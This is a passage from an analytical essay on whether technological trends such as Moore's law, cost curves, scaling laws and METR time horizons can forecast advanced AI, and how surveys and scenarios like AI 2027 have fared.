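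Tuomi argues that Moore's law neither described the industry accurately nor drove it, because people kept changing what the law meant and choosing data to fit. In 1975, for example, Moore calculated that larger chips and finer lines explained a 640-fold increase in components since 1959. He credited clever design with another 100-fold increase, which brought the total to 64,000, close to his forecast. But his own graph showed about 32,000 components on the chip in question. He had also switched from counting components on the most economical chip to counting them on the most complex one.

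Mollick found another reason the early trend looks so smooth. Moore's graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he left out those that fell well short of what manufacturers could have made. But Mollick also found a real regularity in 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Their density doubled about every 26 months, a trend that accounted for 76% of the variation. So Tuomi's criticism is strongest for the law's first fifteen years or so.

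### What would separate the two readings

If materials and physics set the pace of a technological trend, the trend should begin before anyone notices it and continue at the same rate when firms change their plans. If firms' planning sets the pace, the rate should change when their targets change.

Kevin Kelly relies on the first kind of evidence in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Hard disks began improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced a similar rise in computing per dollar back to 1900, across five kinds of machine, starting with electromechanical calculators. Mollick's 26-month doubling began more than a decade before the first roadmap, though he thinks foreign competition did much to maintain it. These cases show that a trend can begin without a published target, but not that it can begin without people competing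 to build better machines.

There is also good evidence that people can change the rate of improvement. IBM dominated the early disk business and improved density by about 25% a year until 1991. When smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM set itself a target of 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the rate was above 100%. Telephone companies had taken 79 months to halve the cost of carrying data, but after deregulation and the spread of optical fibre they took 12. Kelly accepts that money and laws affect the rate, and claims only that the direction comes from the technology.

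Kelly also asks why, if belief made chips improve so quickly, it hasn't done the same for solar panels, since investors would love that too. This is a poor example because he is wrong that solar prices have not fallen exponentially. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the price of solar modules had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980, which is an exponential decline, though slower than that of chips. Nuclear power is a better example for Kelly, because optimism did not make reactors cheap. American cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

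Chipmakers met a similar limit. Around 2004 Intel and its rival AMD reached what University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series* calls a "thermal wall". Both companies had strong reasons to keep raising speeds, and their customers expected it, but chips that ran any faster would have overheated, so they put several processors on each chip instead.

Sustaining the trend also took increasing effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A steady line on a graph can therefore hide a rapidly growing research budget. Physics made smaller transistors possible and useful, but Moore's law lasted because firms kept paying more to make them. It is therefore a better example of a conditional trend than of technology advancing by itself.

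### Forecast errors in 53 technologies

People can measure how well a trend predicts without knowing what causes it. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made forecasts from past years by extending the trend in the data available at the time, and compared those forecasts with what happened.

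They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (negative if the product is getting cheaper) and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In logarithms, equal steps are equal percentage changes. In a random walk, a bad year raises all later costs. Earlier researchers usually drew a straight line through the data instead and assumed that costs would return to it after a bad year.

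To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest cost and extends the average change over the past *m* years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, adding *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the average change from only *m* years, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending it over *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². The total is:

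variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Suppose *K* is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar modules, and the forecaster has 20 years of data and looks 10 years ahead. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34, and its square root is 0.58. Converted back from a logarithm, this is a typical error of a factor of about 1.8. If *μ* is −0.10, meaning costs have been falling by about 9.5% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the actual cost will be between 21% and 66% of today's.

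This simple formula is too optimistic. When Farmer and Lafond compared it with real forecasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. They corrected for this autocorrelation by carrying part of each year's shock, *θ*, into the next year. The variance becomes *K*²*A*/(1 + *θ*²), where

*A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

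Farmer and Lafond chose a value of 0.63 for *θ* because it fitted the errors well. In the example, this value raises the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, and the chance that the product ends up more expensive than it is today from 4% to 10%. But when Farmer and Lafond averaged their estimates of *θ* for individual technologies, they got only 0.25.

With that correction, the model accounted well for 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted at the longest ranges, though the evidence there was limited. Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, giving them about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central estimate for 2030 works out at about 15 cents a watt. By 2024, modules were already selling for around 10 cents a watt on the world market. Prices fell faster than the central forecast but stayed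 within the range that the method allows.

The test is a weaker guide to new technologies because Farmer and Lafond included only products whose costs had clearly fallen over their full history, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. This excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. In Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, the economist William Nordhaus makes the related point that such laws almost by definition describe technologies that survived, so they are little help with very young ones.

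#### Time or production?

Costs may also fall because people make more of something. Wright's law describes this by relating a product's cost to the total number ever made. If each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%, and the total doubles every two years, then the cost falls by 20% every two years, and a graph of cost against time looks as regular as one against production. The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that whenever production grows exponentially, Wright's law is equivalent to a law in which cost falls exponentially with time.

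*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law and a law based on time. In the vast majority of cases, their errors were similar in size and in the same direction. A forecaster can therefore often use either, but they have opposite implications for determinism. If solar panel production stopped, the law based on time would still predict falling prices, while Wright's law would not. Data from a growing industry can hardly show which is right, because production continued throughout.

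### Laws of acceleration

Some writers have looked for a law governing technology as a whole, not just single products. Their confidence often comes from successes with narrower trends. Kelly recounts that the US Air Force plotted the speed records of flying machines in 1953 and that, on the resulting curve, something could reach orbit within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. But extending the same curve later would have been a mistake, since the speed record for crewed jet aircraft has stood since 1976.

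The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904. He measured progress by the world's coal output, which he noted had doubled roughly every ten years since 1840. At that rate, output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew only about tenfold.

In 1909 Adams extended his law to human thought. He supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next phase about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in 2025. Fisher and Severini quote him describing the end of the curve as "a straight line to infinity".

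The date 2025, which looks prophetic now that AI is advancing so quickly, depends on Adams's choice of units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if he had counted in months, the electrical phase would have lasted five years instead of seventeen. A real law of history would give the same result in either unit.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made a more careful argument. In 1983 he wrote that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a singularity beyond which nobody could predict events. Fisher and Severini call this the first published statement that the singularity was inevitable. Vinge was less sure how it would happen, and said the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA he gave three reasons to expect the singularity: technology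 was accelerating, intelligent machines could design better ones, and people would compete to build them first.

Vinge could, without contradiction, be sure the event would happen and not know what would follow it, but his indifference to the process leading to it is harder to defend. If nobody knows what steps remain, nobody can check whether one of them is impossible or needs an idea as elusive as the neutron chain reaction was in 1933.

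Exponential growth never produces a mathematical singularity, because a quantity that doubles every ten years is still finite at every future date. To reach infinity in a finite time, the quantity has to double faster and faster. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Machines that design better machines might shorten the doubling time for a while, but the growth of any physical system would have to slow before the twenty years were over.

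Kurzweil made the fullest attempt to turn these ideas into a law. He agreed that individual technologies slow down as they mature, but he thought a new one takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to the history of the universe, from the first chemical structures through life and brains to computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity, in which human and machine intelligence merge, in 2045.

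His account of computing is the strongest part of his argument, because computing per dollar did keep rising across several kinds of machine. The cosmic version is much weaker because it depends on lists of milestones, and people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones. A list that gives one entry to the origin of complex cells and separate entries to the telephone and the personal computer will show events crowding together, whether or not change has sped up.

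A successor also does not always appear. Kelly suggests that when one measure of progress slows, people start to care about another, as buyers of digital cameras did once they had enough pixels. This is often true, but it makes a law of acceleration very hard to refute, because someone can nearly always find a measure that is still rising.

### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, supplied some of the data that Kurzweil used and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as it nears the limit. In his view, Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the curve would take to level off.

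Early data can hardly settle such a dispute. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double each period. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow logistic curves, the standard S-curves, that level off at 10,000 and 1,000.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
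| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five periods the numbers differ by about 3%, which ordinary noise would hide. By the fifteenth, the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. An S-curve can work well when the ceiling is known from physics or arithmetic, but a ceiling estimated from early growth may be badly wrong.

In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini note that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had said that his forecast was only notional. Still, internet use should have been an easy case, because it cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for machine intelligence. Signal speed and the energy that computing requires set physical limits, but these may lie far above human ability.

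### Fisher and Severini's three questions

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think this is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini's main example of the weak kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a future beyond present human limits depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

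They also divide sceptics into weak and strong. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, think that people can forecast technology over the long run but that transformationalists use the wrong curve. Strong sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts so far ahead. Under this classification, Modis and Kurzweil have more in common with each other than with Boden, since both trust a single curve to describe very different things.

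According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view on the matter has to answer three questions:

- Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and could they tell if they had?
- How far back and how far ahead should people look when they predict technology?
- Will technical progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

They wrote in January 2025 that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". This is strictly true, because nobody can prove a forecast, and it is a fair reply to anyone who claims certainty. But evidence can make one answer much more likely than another, and it can help answer all three questions more than their paper suggests.

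The evidence on the first has changed most. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and computers have checked some of the proofs line by line. Fisher and Severini describe intelligence as depending on the beliefs of the observer, and they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people will not do better than people. A correct proof that no human had found is direct evidence against Acemoglu's argument, and its correctness does not depend on what an observer believes. Denying that the machine understands its proof is a poor reason to think that AI will not transform society, because employers and armies will care mainly about what a machine can do.

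Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Success there is weaker evidence about management or diplomacy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. The results are therefore strong evidence that machines can do difficult intellectual work, but they do not establish that machines can do all of it.

Farmer and Lafond used past data to make forecasts of technology costs and measured how quickly the errors grew over twenty years. Nobody can run the same test on a curve that begins with the Big Bang, because there is only one history of the universe and nobody listed its milestones in advance. The evidence therefore supports extending some cost trends for a decade or two, with wide margins of error, but offers almost no support for laws of cosmic history.

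Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years and present it as a problem for transformationalists. But progress depends on both the amount of research and its productivity. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, progress continues at the same rate. AI systems that do research could increase that number much faster than universities can train people. It is uncertain whether this increase will outpace the decline in research productivity, but economists can measure both as the work proceeds.

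### From cheaper computing to intelligence

Every argument from a technological trend to AGI needs the premise that whatever is improving will produce intelligence, so even a perfect forecast of hardware is not enough. A cost trend predicts the price of something people can already make, but does not by itself predict that they will be able to make something new. Solar modules, for example, became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but their function was still to turn sunlight into electricity.

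Kurzweil tried to connect trends in computing to artificial general intelligence by comparing computers with brains. He estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He thought brain research would provide the software by 2029.

The argument's one real strength is that exponential growth makes large errors in the estimate less important. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, reaching that level takes only ten more doublings, or twenty years at one doubling every two years. But this helps only if computing is all that AI lacks, and a graph of chip prices cannot show whether researchers also need a new idea.

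The premise also has to include how much intelligence increases with computing. Suppose each doubling of computing adds one point to a system's score on some test of ability. If computing doubles every two years, the score rises by only half a point a year, even though the hardware is improving exponentially. A system 20 points short of human level would need 40 years to reach it. If each doubling added five points, the same hardware trend would close the gap in eight years.

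The link between computing power and AI capabilities has much better support now than when Kurzweil wrote. Researchers have measured how language models' errors shrink as computing grows, and systems trained with far more computing have gained abilities that their predecessors lacked. But developers also improved their algorithms, collected more data and spent far more money, and each of these could slow down for its own reasons. Bostrom's two conditions, that hardware trends continue and that superintelligence is possible, are therefore not quite enough, because progress could still stall for lack of something other than hardware.

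## How well have forecasts of advanced AI done?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of questioners in a five-minute typed conversation. Computers did not do this reliably until more than twenty years after the date he gave. Later forecasters have mostly tried to predict when AI will be able to do whatever people can, which is harder to recognise. Some rely on expert judgement, some on trends in inputs such as computing power, and others on trends in what AI systems can already do.

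### Expert judgement

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 95 dated predictions made since 1950 to test the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

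That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala used a column recording how each prediction was made, not who made it, so Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. They agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The joke therefore fits enthusiasts better than the field as a whole. Enthusiasts are probably also overrepresented, because, as the AI risk research institute MIRI points out, people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so publicly.

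Surveys reduce this problem by asking a whole group of researchers, including those who have made no public prediction. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1973 survey in which most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. They were right, though their answer allowed for any date from 2023 onward.

The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, for which 2,778 researchers were questioned in autumn 2023. They were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them that way. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

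The combined forecast in 2023 gave an even chance of advanced AI by 2047. Answers to the same question had put that date at 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so it moved only one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in the next year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

Wording made an even bigger difference. Respondents who chose a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years ahead, while those who chose a probability for each year put it 34 years ahead. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The result also depends on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

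Treating 2047 as the date AI researchers believe in would therefore be a mistake. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is more informative, because the question stayed the same. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents gave an estimate of 34 years, less than the 37 years from both halves of the 2022 respondents combined.

### Scaling laws and Cotra's estimate

A neural scaling law relates a network's errors to its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such laws for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022. Hoffmann's version is:

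*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, *N* is the number of adjustable connections in the network, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Other researchers later corrected these constants, but the same form of equation still fitted the data.

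With 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives an error of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and cuts the excess to 0.12. Progress of this kind is predictable, but each further improvement takes much more computing. The formula predicts only how well a model guesses text, so it can't be used to predict when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

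In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI training with biology. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of the time. Her lowest estimate was the computing a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations in all. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which relied partly on scaling laws. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing, given expected trends in chip prices, algorithms and budgets.

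Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

The method makes its assumptions easy to inspect, but its estimates vary enormously. Even if affordable computing, including gains from better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, it would reach the highest estimate 34 years after the lowest. GPT-4 is also evidence against the lowest estimate, because OpenAI trained it in 2022 with about twenty times that much computing, by outside estimates, and it did not transform the economy.

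### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of software and research tasks, with extra pay for speed or success, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model works.

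OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years, which fits METR's original estimate of one doubling about every seven months.

The trend then sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

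METR also reports a stricter 80% horizon. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), most forecasters expected this horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. In October, Todd thought it looked on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Newer values are harder to measure because the latest models fail few of the tasks, even in the revised set used in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

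The forecaster must also decide what horizon would count as automating a programmer's job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this is unclear and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. If the answer is a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, at the 80% standard, getting there from three hours would take between nine and ten doublings. That is about three years if each doubling takes four months, and five and a half years if each takes seven.

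Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the threshold in his forecast from three years of work to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His forecast extends a measured trend, but the threshold the trend has to reach is still a matter of expert judgement.

### AI 2027 and its graders

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* with several co-authors. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He adds that detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine but makes the whole story less likely to come true.

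The group graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it put progress on numerical measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a development expected after twelve months would take about eighteen. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
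|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined such results. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. Coding time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the group's model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said that the low score for how much AI speeds up software research was mostly due to the group lowering its estimate of the starting level.

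The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* also checks the scenario, giving each prediction a page with evidence for and against it. Todd cites a later estimate by the AI Futures Project that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, and he considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

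*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

These grades mostly cover the less surprising parts of both forecasts. AI companies could grow as fast as *AI 2027* predicted without AI then becoming superintelligent within a year. A good early record makes the rest of the scenario more credible, but it cannot test the predicted jump to superintelligence.

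### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

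The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate for AI. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

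They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on recent evidence about the same company. METR also said it would not be surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

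Other forecasters expect AGI much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median date of 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

Different definitions probably explain little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues use what looks like a harder standard, beating top experts at virtually everything, but they expect AI to meet it much sooner. Timing may explain more, because the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and METR's estimate. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI that speeds up AI research will keep doing so.

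Lee also discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, whose latest list of predictions ends with "AGI 2027". The report does not define the term, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong. Of the report's more precise forecasts, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good subject for scoring forecasts because people can agree on whether somebody has solved a problem. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events, gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal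 scores in July 2025.

One surprise does not prove that a forecaster was careless, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But forecasters kept underestimating progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most people expected. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

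Professional researchers did no better at forecasting AI's progress on open problems. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, they expected two mathematical ones to take AI the longest. They predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years and solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize, in 27 years. In a survey a year later, the median forecast for solving such prize problems was about 2054.

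In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

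Before AI, mathematicians solved open problems at a low and fairly regular rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35% of open problems in six months, or about one-third of a problem from a list of 100. The two collections of problems differ, but no plausible correction for that would raise one-third of a problem to 32. The historical rate would have given a forecaster a reasonable estimate of what human mathematicians would do.

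We cannot tell from AI's successes how often it fails. In August OpenAI announced ten results, each costing less than $2,000, on problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Corrections reveal only some of the failures. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Grossman (2026) recounts in *Mathslopapocalypse* that it withdrew three and revised 14 within a day.

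In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why the arrival of AI is hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", meaning progress through work and money, from "insight", meaning an unexpected idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody could say when someone would have the idea that settled the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala were right about that, but they did not consider that grind might produce a machine that supplies insight. A forecaster who knew none of the solutions could then estimate roughly when such machines would start to solve famous problems.

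Hardly anyone got that estimate right. Todd followed AI benchmarks closely but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

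### Errors of direction, order and date

Forecasters have been most successful at predicting the general direction of AI progress, but they have sometimes got even that wrong. In a randomised trial run by METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools from early 2025 to save them time, but their work took longer with the tools than without them. Aschenbrenner also got the direction wrong in his prediction about openly available models.

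In the 2023 survey, researchers expected robots to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, five years before AI could prove publishable theorems. That order was wrong, because AI can now prove such theorems and robots still cannot wire a house. A technology tree could not have prevented this mistake, because neither ability requires the other. The order in which independent technologies arrive depends on how hard each problem turns out to be and how much effort people put into it.

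Forecasts of advanced AI most often get the date wrong, and they have erred in both directions. Turing's predicted date was too early, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 were about 24 years too late on the prize problems. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who added twenty years to every AI forecast because of the failures of earlier decades would have done very badly in this period.

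Todd covers a short period, however, and most of his measures are test scores and revenue. He also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on total output and employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which people overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. They predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

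### Forecasts with conditions

Nearly all these forecasts hold only if certain conditions do, and their authors usually state at least one.

| Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|
| Machines better than people at every task by 2047 (Grace and colleagues) | Science continues without major disruption |
| Transformative AI by about 2050, later 2040 (Cotra) | Cheaper chips, better algorithms and growing budgets |
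| AI matching people on months-long research projects in under a decade (METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*) | Recent trends hold |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The conditions matter because a steady trend may only reflect steady investment. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if one of its inputs had been half as large. The researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have made the most difference. They thought less data, less money, fewer researchers or weaker algorithms would each have slowed progress substantially as well. If they are right, the steady trends in AI progress depend on many people continuing to fund it.

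Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for such hidden conditions with a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which the forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the forecast would still have worked. They thought that Moore's law would survive most changes, as long as there was a market economy and no major catastrophe. METR's trend would probably survive the absence of any single AI company, because several rivals were building similar models. It would be much less likely to survive if investors had refused to spend billions of dollars on training.

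As with the Moon landing, a successful forecast does not show that the outcome was inevitable. *AI 2027* was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but the company's directors or a government could have stopped its growth.

A missed date does not show that the outcome was open. The researchers who did not expect a machine to solve a Millennium Prize problem until 2050 were wrong about what existing methods could do, and knew little about the causes of progress. The result may already have been very likely when they were surveyed, given the computing that companies had ordered and the methods they were using.

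The recent record also contains almost no test of whether AI progress would keep its pace if funding fell sharply or a government restricted training, because the main inputs have mostly grown together since 2020. Companies and governments will determine whether Lifland and colleagues' condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" holds, and no one can predict their decisions from scaling laws or time horizons.

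## Would competition defeat any attempt to refuse or delay advanced AI?

If competition made a deliberate slowdown impossible, forecasters could safely assume that none would happen. Barnett and colleagues came close to saying this in October 2025, in the essay that cites the telephone and the Aztecs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Inventions follow soon after their preconditions exist, whoever makes them.
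2. Societies cannot refuse a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
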